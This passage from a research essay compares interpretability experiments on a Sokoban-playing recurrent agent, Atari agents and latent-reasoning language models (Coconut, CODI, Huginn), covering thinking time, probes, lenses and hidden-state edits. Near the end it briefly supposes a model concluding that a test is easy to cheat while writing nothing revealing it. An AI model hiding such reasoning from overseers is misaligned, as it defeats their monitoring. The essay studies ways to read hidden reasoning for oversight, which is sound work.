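Extra thinking steps sometimes hurt the agent's performance. The agent solved one level with anything from 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. On another level, six steps led it to a slower solution with needless backtracking. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted the network to larger levels designed by people. Most collections of these levels benefited from two to four thinking steps but not from more, although one level needed 128. On a series of long zig-zag corridors, the agent solved every level up to 15 by 15 but no larger ones, regardless of the number of thinking steps. Thinking steps repeat the procedure the network has learned, so they can't help with a level that procedure can't handle.

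Most of the agent's benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. After about 200 million steps, the benefit plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent was getting better at recognising when a medium level required thought and was taking the extra time without being given it.

### Pacing

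The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had no action for standing still, but it could walk in a circle. It sometimes left a square and returned to it without touching a box, which changed nothing on the board and lost it 0.1 points per step. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, after merging overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps of a level.

Solving a level in 30 steps earns 23 points more than never placing a box, and six steps of waiting lose 0.6 points. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 2.6 percentage points. But the agent trained on unfiltered levels, nearly all of which it learned to solve anyway, so waiting at the start of every level would reduce its reward. Training also discounts future rewards by 3 percent per step, which further penalises delay. Waiting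 therefore increases expected reward only on levels where a hasty push is likely to make the level unsolvable.

The cycles could also be mistakes that training never removed. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in several ways, beginning with the quality of the plan, and found that cycles tended to start when the agent had a poor plan. They scored their probe for box directions with F1, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of actual moves it caught. On hard levels, the score averaged 51.1 percent at the start of a cycle and 68.1 percent at steps outside cycles, matched for the time elapsed in the level.

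The plan's F1 also improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step against 1.37. On medium levels, F1 improved by 1.40 points per step against 0.84. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a plan that scores 51 percent has more room to improve than one that scores 68, and matching for time does not correct for that. The plan might have improved just as quickly if the agent had walked straight towards a box. The distributions also overlap, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some cycles may be accidental.

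A stronger test made the agent take six thinking steps before its first move, which eliminated about 75 percent of the early cycles. If the layout of the walls had caused these cycles, they should have persisted after the thinking steps. A smaller DRC, with one layer and one tick per move, also moved in cycles, and the same treatment eliminated over 60 percent of them.

Walking around might still be useful in itself, perhaps because the player's changing position helps the network work out a route. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the agent just before it began a cycle of $N$ steps and gave it $N$ thinking steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, the length of the median solution to a training level. In those levels, at least, the agent needed the extra time to compute rather than the movement.

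None of this shows that training encouraged the behaviour, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks with an added action for standing still. Moving always carried a penalty of 0.1 points, while the penalty for pausing was 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05, depending on the network. With smaller pause penalties, the agents replaced more of their circling with pauses. Agents that circled by accident would have had no reason to make this switch. The total time they spent waiting stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the agents had only been taking advantage of the smaller penalty.

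The retrained networks solved between 60 and 70 percent of levels, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as similar performance. That 10-point difference is about twice the benefit of six thinking steps, and it makes the networks' waiting times harder to compare. Each network also trained for 800 million steps, less than half as long as the main agent.

I think the experiments show that most early cycles give the agent computing time that it uses, and make it likely that training rewarded this. They don't show that the agent decides to stop and think as a person might. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle, its F1 score was only 31 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for always answering yes. Some cycles look more like indecision. In a level with two equally good routes to a target, the agent took three steps right, came back,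 and went left.

### Atari agents with memory they don't need

The Sokoban agent may be unusual in using its hidden state. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Fern and Greydanus studied the role of memory in recurrent agents that play Atari games. They simplified the memory until they could see which parts affected play, but didn't change how long the agents computed.

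The method compresses the hidden state through a narrow layer whose units can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and then expands it again. A second such layer does the same for the screen's features. Each combination of values in the hidden-state layer becomes one state of a Moore machine, a finite diagram in which every state has an action attached and each observation leads to a next state. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states. On small artificial games with known solutions, the method recovered the correct machine in all but one setting.

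The machine for the perfect Pong agent shrank from around 380 states to as few as three. Each observation led to the same state and action whatever had come before, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent needed no memory. They found that the Bowling and Freeway agents ignored the screen and went through a fixed sequence of actions, which in Freeway meant moving up at every step. In Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing, the machines used both memory and the screen. The Breakout machine scored at most 423 against the original agent's 773, partly because it failed to press the button that restarts play after the first board.

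Two of the same researchers, Koul and Fern, later helped revise this interpretation. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argued that merging states had combined situations that a person would regard as different. They left the machines unmerged and looked for decision points, where the next state depends on what is on the screen. One Bowling machine had 630 states and only five decision points. They then removed branches one at a time, keeping each removal if the score held up. In all seven Atari games they tested, this eliminated every decision point, so each agent could score as well as before by playing a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen.

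So Pong was described first as a game that needs no memory, and then as one that can be played without seeing the screen. Both descriptions can be right, because these versions of the games contain no randomness. If the agent plays the same way, the same screens appear in the same order every time. The current screen and the agent's place in the sequence therefore each determine the other, so we can't tell from the agent's score which one the network relies on.

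Danesh and colleagues also show how easily such an agent could be misread. In one Pong machine, the only remaining decision point determined which loop the machine entered. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the machine entered a different loop for each. Removing all the loops but one did not lower its score. Because the decision depended on the ball and the tips of the paddles, a researcher who looked only at which pixels mattered would have found a sensible explanation for it as strategy.

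Observations mattered when there was more uncertainty. When Danesh and colleagues applied the method to CartPole, in which the player balances a pole from a random starting position, two decision points remained. In a simulated moon landing, 184 remained in one machine and 230 in another. On Atari games with added randomness, the method did not produce machines that they could easily analyse. A Sokoban agent can't rely on a memorised sequence because each level has a new layout, which may be why it computes so much more in its hidden state than the Pong agent does.

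### Stopping continuous thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied a similar question in language models in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, each of which normally produces six continuous thoughts before it answers. To force an early answer, they inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts. For each problem, they recorded how many thoughts the model needed before its answer matched its usual one and stayed the same with further thoughts.

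Two of their datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, test logic by giving the model statements that place one category inside another and asking whether something belongs to a particular category. A full solution takes six steps in PrOntoQA and three to six in ProsQA, which has more chains of statements that don't lead to the answer. On both, the models almost always gave their usual answer even with no continuous thoughts. Models trained to write out their reasoning still needed between 47 and 98 percent of it to reach theirs.

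This casts doubt on Hao and colleagues' explanation of Coconut's success on these tasks. They suggested that a continuous thought can hold several paths at once, letting the model search them in parallel. If it does, the search makes little difference to the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the model may do some searching while it reads the question, or during its thoughts when they run in full. But it can do well without the thoughts.

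On GSM8k-Aug, a set of arithmetic word problems, all the models needed at least some of their thoughts, but the latent reasoners needed a smaller share than the models that wrote theirs out. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used only arithmetic problems for the rest of their study, which was on decoding the thoughts.

A model can depend on its latent thoughts without benefiting from them. If it was trained to answer after six thoughts, it may do badly after two simply because it has had little training in answering at that point. To find out whether latent reasoning helps, we would have to compare the model with one trained to answer immediately. The usual comparison of this kind is misleading. On ProsQA, Coconut built on GPT-2 scored 98.0 percent, while a model trained to answer directly scored 76.0 percent, but only Coconut was trained on the gold reasoning traces.

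Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed this difference by training single models to work in three modes: answering directly, writing out the reasoning, or using continuous thoughts (the latent mode). All three modes share the same weights and training data. They trained twelve models, one for each combination of dataset, base model and method. The table gives the accuracy of the latent mode minus that of the other modes, in percentage points, so a positive number means latent reasoning did better.

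| Model | Latent minus direct, ProsQA | Latent minus direct, arithmetic | Latent minus written, arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 0.0 | −0.3 | −19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | +0.9 | −29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | +0.2 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4 | −2.4 | −19.9 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute Coconut's 22-point advantage on ProsQA to training, because a model trained on the reasoning traces does just as well when it answers immediately. Latent reasoning and direct answering also performed similarly on PrOntoQA, differing by at most 0.3 points. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 models scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning than when they reasoned latently, by 6.0 points for Coconut and 7.4 for CODI.

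The arithmetic results are more surprising, because the early-stopping experiment suggested that continuous thoughts mattered there. Only CODI on GPT-2 gained much from them. The other three models did about as well or slightly better when they answered directly, even though written reasoning would have raised their scores by at least 19 points. These problems therefore benefit from intermediate steps, but continuous thoughts supply those steps poorly in most of these models.

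### More loops in Huginn

A recurrent-depth model allows a closer match to the Sokoban experiment, because a researcher can add loops to a trained model without changing its input. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Huginn this way on GSM8K arithmetic problems, using between 4 and 256 loops. It used instructions and worked examples to make the model answer immediately, so any intermediate steps would have to take place in the hidden state.

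| Loops | Correct answers without written reasoning |
|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 4.70% |
| 128 | 4.93% |
| 256 | 4.62% |

Accuracy rises until 32 loops, the average number used in training, and then stays about the same. When Lu and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning, it got 24.87 percent right under strict marking and 38.13 percent under more flexible marking, a far larger improvement than it gained from multiplying the number of loops by 64.

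Huginn's curve has roughly the same shape as the agent's, an early gain followed by a plateau, but the gain is much smaller. Six thinking steps take the agent's hidden state through 54 more layers, and the agent then solves about a fifth of the medium levels it would otherwise fail. Going from 4 to 32 loops adds 112 layers to Huginn, which then correctly answers about 2 percent of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

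Part of the reason may be that GSM8K is too hard for Huginn in this setting. Even on questions like "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", it was right only 19 percent of the time without writing out intermediate steps. If a model can't reliably combine two operations internally, running the same layers again won't give it that ability, just as extra computing time didn't let the Sokoban agent solve the longer zig-zag levels. The logic datasets are too easy, since the models can solve them without latent reasoning. An experiment on computing time is most informative when the system sometimes succeeds but often runs out of time, which is much truer of the medium Sokoban levels than of GSM8K for Huginn or ProsQA for Coconut.

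These figures do not show that looping is useless. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that more loops improve Huginn's performance on reasoning tasks, and their experiment tests only what it can do without written reasoning. Koi-4B, a later looped model, scored higher with four loops than with one. It was also writing out its reasoning, so the loops may have improved each written step without carrying out a hidden chain of steps. Separating these possibilities would require varying the number of loops, with and without written reasoning, on problems of moderate difficulty.

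### Would the agent have predicted this?

Someone who knew only that thinking steps help the Sokoban agent would have wrongly expected Coconut and CODI to need their continuous thoughts on logic problems, and most of these language models to do better at arithmetic with thoughts than without. For Huginn, they would have predicted the direction of the effect correctly but badly misjudged its size. The agent's improvement with extra time seems about as likely whether or not a latent reasoner makes good use of its own extra time, which would put the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule near 1.

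A DRC with its memory wiped at every move solves 95 percent of easy levels, and Atari agents with 32 memory units can play from a fixed script. These less famous results would have been a better guide, because they give a reason to check whether a task requires hidden computation before trying to interpret that computation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recommend the same check for language models.

The comparison is also limited because Taufeeque and colleagues gave their agent extra computing time, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave their models less than usual. A system could need all its usual computation but gain nothing from more, or it could gain from more on hard problems while needing none on easy ones. Only Huginn has been tested with computing times both below and above its training average.

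I suspect the larger difference is how much each system could gain during training by using its time. In Sokoban, a hasty push can make the level unsolvable, and the agent can delay it for a penalty of 0.1 points per step. It therefore learned both to use extra time and to take it when needed. Coconut and CODI always get exactly six thoughts, with no penalty for using them or leaving them idle. They also learn from gold reasoning traces, which may teach them to reach the answer while reading the question. That seems to have been enough for the logic problems, and once the answer is available before the first thought, training puts little pressure on the models to make the six thoughts useful.

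Huginn does not control how long it computes either. Its developers varied the number of loops at random in training, so it had to predict the next token reasonably well wherever the loop stopped. This training rewards a state that becomes useful quickly and then stays stable, much like the plateau that Lu and colleagues found. The agent could wait for a better plan before committing to one, but Huginn has to produce its next token whenever the loop ends.

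Ouro would be a better candidate for showing the agent's kind of pacing, because its training also teaches it how many loops to use. Researchers could repeat the pause-penalty experiment on such a model by retraining it with different penalties per loop. If it kept using extra loops on the questions where they improved its answers, even as the penalty rose, its behavior would be much closer to the Sokoban agent's than anything yet seen in Coconut, CODI or Huginn.

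## Experiments that read the hidden state

Extra thinking steps help the Sokoban agent avoid hasty pushes, but its solve rate does not show what those steps change inside the network. To find out, researchers have trained probes on the agent's hidden state, while for language models they have mostly used vocabulary projection. With either method, researchers need something to check the readings against, and what is available for this differs considerably between game agents and language models.

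### How to build a plan probe

The labels for a plan probe come from the agent's later moves, so the researcher first lets the agent play a level to the end, saving the hidden state at every move. For a box probe, each square's label is the direction in which a box next leaves it, or "never" if no box does.

The next step is to fit a linear model. Let $g_{x,y}$ be the 32 cell-state numbers that one layer holds for the square at column $x$ and row $y$. The probe has one list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each label $k$, and gives that label the score

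$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y}$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. It uses the same weights for every square, so running it across the whole board produces a map of arrows, and the researcher can check whether the arrows join up into routes.

Bush and colleagues deliberately used small probes, because a large network could work out a route from the board by itself, and its success would reveal little about the agent. Their single-square probes had 160 weights, 32 for each of five labels. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board instead of the hidden state. A linear probe cannot do much planning, so if it succeeds on the hidden state and fails on the board, the agent's network has done the planning.

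Accuracy is a poor measure here because roughly nine squares in ten have the box label "never", and a probe that always gave that answer would be right about 90 percent of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated F1 for each label from its precision $P$ (how many predictions were right) and its recall $R$ (how many true cases the probe found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, so the four directions together count four times as much as "never".

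### What the probes found

Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000, all on ordinary levels from the easiest grade. For each square, they probed for the direction in which a box next leaves it and the direction in which the agent next steps onto it. The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged from the scores they list for each label. The wider probes also use the eight neighbouring squares as input.

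| Input to the probe | Boxes, one square | Boxes, 3 by 3 squares | Agent, one square | Agent, 3 by 3 squares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Picture of the board | 25 | 52 | 23 | 46 |
| Layer 1 | 87 | 94 | 80 | 88 |
| Layer 2 | 93 | 95 | 86 | 89 |
| Layer 3 | 87 | 94 | 85 | 90 |

Probes score much higher on the hidden state than on the board in every column. Bush and colleagues also conclude that the network stores its plan for a square at that square, because the wider probes do only slightly better. This fits layer 2, but in layers 1 and 3 the wider box probes gain about seven points, so some of the information there seems to be stored at neighbouring squares.

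Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes the cell state and output of all three layers, 192 numbers per square, and tested them on hard levels. F1 was 86.4 percent for box directions and 72.3 percent for agent directions. These figures are not directly comparable with Bush's because the levels are harder and the agent label records how the agent leaves a square rather than how it arrives. Bush and colleagues tried both labels and found the departure label somewhat harder to read from a single square, which may explain part of the lower F1 for agent directions. Another possible reason is that the agent can often walk to a box by several equally short paths, while a box usually has few safe routes.

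Bush's group scored its probes on standard Boxoban games and used simple toy levels for the experiments in which it edited the hidden state. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the group evaluated its probes on toy levels, but that is true only of the editing experiments.

The FAR.AI box probe also predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Half of the training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer, so on a long level the hidden state contains most of the box routes well before the agent carries them out. The 90 percent figure counts only moves that happened, so a false arrow on a square that no box ever leaves would lower F1 but not this percentage. The labels also don't record timing, so a correct arrow gives the direction of a push but not whether it comes 5 or 50 steps later.

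The order in which the agent would handle the boxes was harder to read. Probes for the next box it would move reached an F1 of 74.2 percent, and probes for the next target it would fill reached 54.3 percent.

### A map of arrows instead of a list of moves

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes to predict the action the agent would take one to ten steps later. Each probe received a whole layer of the hidden state and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a single-square probe, but these probes did only a little better than probes trained on the board. Bush and colleagues rejected the idea that the agent plans with a list of moves, and suggested that the larger probes' small advantage came from the map of arrows.

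A researcher who tried only the list would have concluded that this agent hardly looks ahead. The failure came from the choice of labels, and more data or a bigger probe might not have fixed it. Guessing the right label format was easier in Sokoban than it will be elsewhere, because the network's hidden state has the shape of the board and each push affects only adjacent squares.

To watch the plan form, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. They scored the decoded plan against what the agent eventually did, and macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. They interpret this as the plan getting better, and Taufeeque and colleagues interpret a similar rise in their own agent the same way. But the rise shows only that the decoded plan is approaching the agent's later behaviour.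 An agent that settled on a hopeless plan and followed it faithfully would score just as well.

A set of hand-made levels gives better evidence that the plan improves. In each level, a corridor leads to a box and a target at its far end. A second target lies in the entrance with a box beside it, and the agent starts next to that box. Pushing the box straight onto the target earns a point but seals the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the 80 levels without any thinking steps. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three thinking steps to solve that many.

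In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded route starts at the far end of the corridor and grows back towards the entrance over successive steps. When the route reaches the entrance, the arrow for the first push changes, and the agent moves the box out of the way instead. The probe readings and the solve rates support each other, because a route that grows a few squares at a time should take longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor.

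Bush and colleagues also changed the walls mid-game. When a new wall blocked a route, the decoded plan switched to another one. When a wall was removed to open a shortcut, the plan sometimes switched to the shortcut and sometimes kept the longer route. These are selected examples without a success rate, but they show that probes can do more than confirm that a plan exists. A researcher can also use them to see that the agent has missed a better route before it makes a push.

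### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The DRC's grid-shaped hidden state makes it unusually easy to probe. The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) lack that advantage. They consist of fully connected and recurrent networks, with nothing in the design to favour maps. They sense only their own movement and were trained with reinforcement learning to reach a point given as a distance in two directions. They succeeded about 95 percent of the time in new environments, drawing on roughly the last 1,000 steps of experience.

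The researchers found maps of the surroundings in these agents' memories, along with neurons that detect collisions. Spatial information can therefore develop in a hidden state that has no spatial layout, which removes one reason to think the Sokoban results are peculiar to the DRC. However, a blind agent needs a record of where it has been because it cannot see, while the Sokoban agent sees the whole board and stores what it is going to do. A latent reasoner working through a problem is more like the Sokoban agent.

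The maps were also selective and depended on the task. If a decoded map lacks some part of the real layout, the decoder may have missed it, or the agent may never have stored it because it had no use for it. Comparing the map with the real layout cannot show which explanation is correct. The Sokoban labels avoid this problem because they are based on the agent's own later choices.

### Finding a known solution in continuous thoughts

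Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for something like a plan in Coconut and CODI. For each arithmetic problem, they projected every thought onto the vocabulary and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens.

In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold reasoning trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut built on GPT-2, the highest-ranked token for one vector is 30, and the vector before it has 3 and 10 near the top. 5 and 8 appear two positions after the 30, followed by 40, and the last vector gives 70. The numbers in the gold trace appear in order, but the plus and multiplication signs are missing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators in any of the models.

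To check for such sequences across more than a thousand problems, they wrote a search that works backwards from the final step of the gold trace. It looks for that step's operands (the numbers used in the calculation) among the top ten tokens at earlier positions. If an operand is itself the result of another step, the search looks for that step's operands earlier still. The trace counts as found only if every step turns up in a possible order.

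For Coconut on GPT-2, the result depends heavily on what counts as a match:

| What counts as a match | Traces found among correct answers |
|---|---:|
| The original gold trace, with every number in the projections | 54% |
| Any of several valid traces, with every number in the projections | 65% |
| Any valid trace, with operands also taken from the question | 93% |

The most generous rule is reasonable, since a model that can look back at the question does not need to copy the question's numbers into a thought. But under this rule, the search no longer requires evidence for those operands. The other three models depended on the rule much more. Their rates were 65 to 71 percent with it and 8 to 17 percent without it, because their thoughts mostly contained intermediate results and not the numbers that went into them.

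A search over ten tokens at each position could easily find a trace by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five traces per question from other problems with the same number of steps. Even under the generous rule, they found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8 percent of cases. This shows that the projections don't contain enough numbers to match just any trace. A harder test would use wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers, since a random trace from another problem will often fail to match because it involves different quantities.

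Longer solutions were much harder to find. On GPT-2, the rate fell from 99 percent on two-step problems to 38 percent on five-step problems for Coconut, and from 85 to 20 percent for CODI. The headline figures are therefore most informative about short problems.

The search can fail on a correct answer even when the model reasoned in an ordinary way. One problem asks how many crabs three people have in total. The gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model's vectors contain 36 and 46 but never 76, so the model seems to have added all three numbers at once. In another problem, the vectors contain 30 where the gold trace has 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as lower bounds. Their examples make that plausible, but a few explained failures cannot show that all the others have similar explanations.

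The search also found a gold trace in 24 to 36 percent of wrong answers. Sometimes the projections show where the model went wrong. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ends up with 100. Coconut correctly got 40 but then answered 140, apparently because it added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The right answer, 60, was still among the ten highest-ranked tokens when the model answered.

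### Decoding without an answer key

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, doesn't need a gold trace, which nobody overseeing a deployed model will have for each question. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each projection and assumes it is the result of a step. It then lists the calculations that could have produced that number from earlier results, numbers in the previous projection and numbers in the question. To choose between them, it changes a number in the question and checks whether the result changes as it should under each calculation.

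In one example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One vector in CODI on Llama projects to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing 22 to 23 doesn't distinguish them, because both formulas give 18, and the vector projects to 18. When 5 is changed to 6, the vector projects to 16, which matches the first formula, while the second gives 18. Changing 10 to 20 leaves the projection at 17, although the second formula gives 7. The method accepts 22 − 5 = 17, then finds 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, and links these steps into a complete solution.

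The method runs three such tests on each candidate step. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the method recovered a complete solution 93 percent of the time if each step had to pass one test, 84 percent if it had to pass two, and 67 percent if it had to pass all three. Requiring only one pass is too lenient, because the wrong candidate in the medal problem also passed one of its three tests. But a correct reading will fail a test if the model solves the altered question by a different route, so the 84 percent figure is probably the most informative.

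For wrong answers, the recovery rate was up to 62 points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore suggest that an overseer could treat a failure to recover a solution as a sign that the answer is unreliable. Part of the difference arises because the method considers only correct arithmetic, so if a model multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 44, no candidate will fit. But a model that misreads the question and calculates correctly, as Coconut did with Bailey's allowance, can still produce a complete and convincing solution to the wrong problem.

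These tests show that a vector follows a particular calculation when the question changes. They don't show that the model uses that vector to reach its answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational. Experiments that edit the vectors directly are a better test of whether the model uses them.

The method also requires problems that break into steps, each with one definite result, using a short, known list of operations. Each number must be a single token, and the numbers must all be different, so that it is clear which one to change. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified. The method does not suit logic puzzles because many of their steps have the same result, true or false. An argument in prose would meet hardly any of these requirements.

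### Contradictory readings from Huginn

Lu and colleagues had less success with Huginn, the recurrent-depth model. They had it answer short sums without written steps, and they read its hidden state after each of the four layers in the loop. With 16 loops, this gives 64 readings per answer.

The experiments projected hidden vectors onto the vocabulary in two ways. The logit lens projects the vector directly, while the coda lens first passes it through the coda, Huginn's two final layers. Both produce a ranking of words, so one might expect them to agree roughly on what a vector contains.

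In the fourth layer, the logit lens gave tokens such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 for the same vector. In the first layer, the logit lens mostly gave numbers, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Across 100 questions, nearly all of the top five tokens from the fourth layer were numerical under the coda lens, but almost none were under the logit lens.

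Huginn's design probably explains why the readings differ. During training, the coda receives only the fourth layer's output, so it hasn't learned to read the first layer's. The output matrix receives only the coda's output. Lu and colleagues add that the fourth layer must supply both the coda and the next loop, which may force it to use a different format from the other layers. A researcher who tried only one lens on one layer could have concluded either that Huginn's hidden state is full of arithmetic or that it is meaningless.

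Lu and colleagues then chose the most readable layer for each lens and checked whether intermediate results appeared before answers. If the model calculates 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in the rankings before the answer, 7. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, with no delay between them. In most examples the two swapped places in the rankings at around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues say this might mean that the model was revising its answer, but they leave this open.

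The experiment gives weak evidence against hidden step-by-step reasoning. The intermediate result and the answer are both single digits, and any digit may rise in the rankings once the model has detected an arithmetic question. Lu and colleagues compared them with the word "the", but a digit that plays no part in the calculation would have been a better control because it could reveal this effect. The 67 questions are also among the easiest in the set, and Huginn may have memorised some of the answers. Lu and colleagues accept that hidden reasoning could exist in a form too subtle for their tools to detect.

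The Sokoban researchers avoided the problem of changing formats by training probes, which can learn whatever format is in their training data, whereas a lens is fixed in advance. Bush and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each layer, and Taufeeque and colleagues fitted one to all three layers together. The same approach would work on Huginn, because a computer can calculate the intermediate results of any sum to use as training labels. Such probes would help show whether the arithmetic is missing or only unreadable with these lenses.

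### Several paths at once?

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut follows several paths at once, based partly on vocabulary projections from ProsQA. When they projected the first thought, the top-ranked category had most of the probability, but the second and third had some too. By the second thought, the probability was more concentrated. They interpreted this pattern as a search that begins broadly and then narrows.

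*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea a mathematical form. If $R_i$ is the set of categories that can be reached in $i$ steps and $e_v$ is the vector that stands for category $v$, then thought number $i$ could be their average:

$$t_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{v \in R_i} e_v$$

Each new thought would extend every path by one step, as in a breadth-first search. A researcher can test for this by taking the dot product of $t_i$ with each category's vector, which should be higher for categories within reach. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in a two-layer model trained from scratch on a version of ProsQA.

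Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpret the original Coconut result differently. They report that the top-ranked category in the first thought is the model's final answer. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues saw would then be rising confidence in an answer the model already had, which fits the finding that Coconut gives the same answers on ProsQA with no thoughts. The spread of probabilities would look the same whether the other categories were paths under exploration or leftover uncertainty.

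Differences in training may explain much of the disagreement. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, confirmed that models trained from scratch to reason in vectors carry out a parallel search on ProsQA, while models that start from an ordinary pretrained language model do not. Both sides could be right about the models they studied. It is unclear whether the from-scratch result holds for models with more than two layers.

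In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used problems with only one valid sequence of steps, so there was nothing to search. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, CODI's thoughts contained the intermediate results when there were fewer than three steps. With more steps, the middle results were missing, and the model calculated the last step only when it answered. This suggests that a continuous-thought model may not hold even one long path in full, though the experiment didn't directly test parallel paths.

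In Sokoban, planning "in parallel" can mean extending several parts of one plan at the same time, or holding two rival routes for the same box and comparing them. Bush and colleagues found that the agent does the first, working forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The second is closer to what Hao and colleagues had in mind, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence of it. Their agent does change its plan, but it seems to replace one route with another instead of keeping both.

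Like the two-layer model, the agent learned from scratch, so training from scratch alone does not produce a search over competing paths. The tasks may explain the difference. A category in ProsQA can lead to several others, and exploring the puzzle carries no penalty, while a grid that stores one arrow per square has little room to store two routes that cross.

### Where the labels come from

| Experiment | What supplies the labels | What the labels can miss |
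|---|---|---|
| Plan probes in Sokoban | The agent's own later moves | Plans that it drops before acting |
| Search for a gold trace | Written solutions to the problem | Valid solutions that nobody listed |
| Forward chaining | The rules of arithmetic and altered questions | Any step that is not a simple sum |
| Lenses on Huginn | The intermediate and final results of each sum | Other ways of reaching the answer |

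Nobody trained the Sokoban agent on the labels that the probes predict. But Coconut and CODI learned from the same kind of written solutions that Dilgren and Wiegreffe later searched for. They also started from models that already stored numbers in a form the output matrix could decode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their encouraging results may be an artefact of this training and may not extend to models with a weaker natural-language prior.

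Hidden states can therefore be readable in both the agent and the continuous-thought models, but probably for different reasons, so the agent's result is only weak evidence that it can predict theirs. Huginn is a fairer test in one respect because, like the agent, it had no gold traces to imitate in its loop, and its readings are the least clear of all. That comparison is also uneven, because researchers used probes fitted to the agent's own layers but fixed lenses for Huginn.

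The Sokoban method suggests another source of labels for language models. A researcher could label each hidden vector with what the model goes on to write, just as the simulator labels each square with what the agent goes on to do. This would require no answer key and would work on prose as well as arithmetic. A probe trained on these labels might detect that a model is heading towards a particular conclusion several sentences before it gets there.

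Labeling a language model's hidden vectors by its later text would miss whatever the model never puts into words. This problem matters little in Sokoban, because a plan can only affect the game through moves, and the simulator records every move. But a language model can work out that a user is mistaken, or that a test is easy to cheat, and write nothing that reveals it. The vector holding that conclusion would then be labeled empty, although it may be the one an overseer most needs to read.

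## Experiments that edit the hidden state

A probe can read a feature accurately even if that feature is only a by-product of some other computation. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that explained at least 97.7 percent of the variance in the agent's estimate of its future reward. They think the probe was probably counting the squares the agent would step on, which almost fully determines the reward. So the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the hidden state stores a separate value for the plan.

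A causal intervention can show whether the network uses a feature, because editing a feature it doesn't use should not change its behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan requires that a simple model can read the plan from the hidden state, and that changing the hidden state changes the agent's actions as the model predicts.

### The smallest edit that changes a reading

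Let $h$ be the activations at one square, $p$ the probe's weights for one label, and $a$ the score we want that label to have. The current score is the dot product $h \cdot p$. The smallest change to $h$ that raises the score to at least $a$ is

$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\; a - h \cdot p)}{|p|^2}$$

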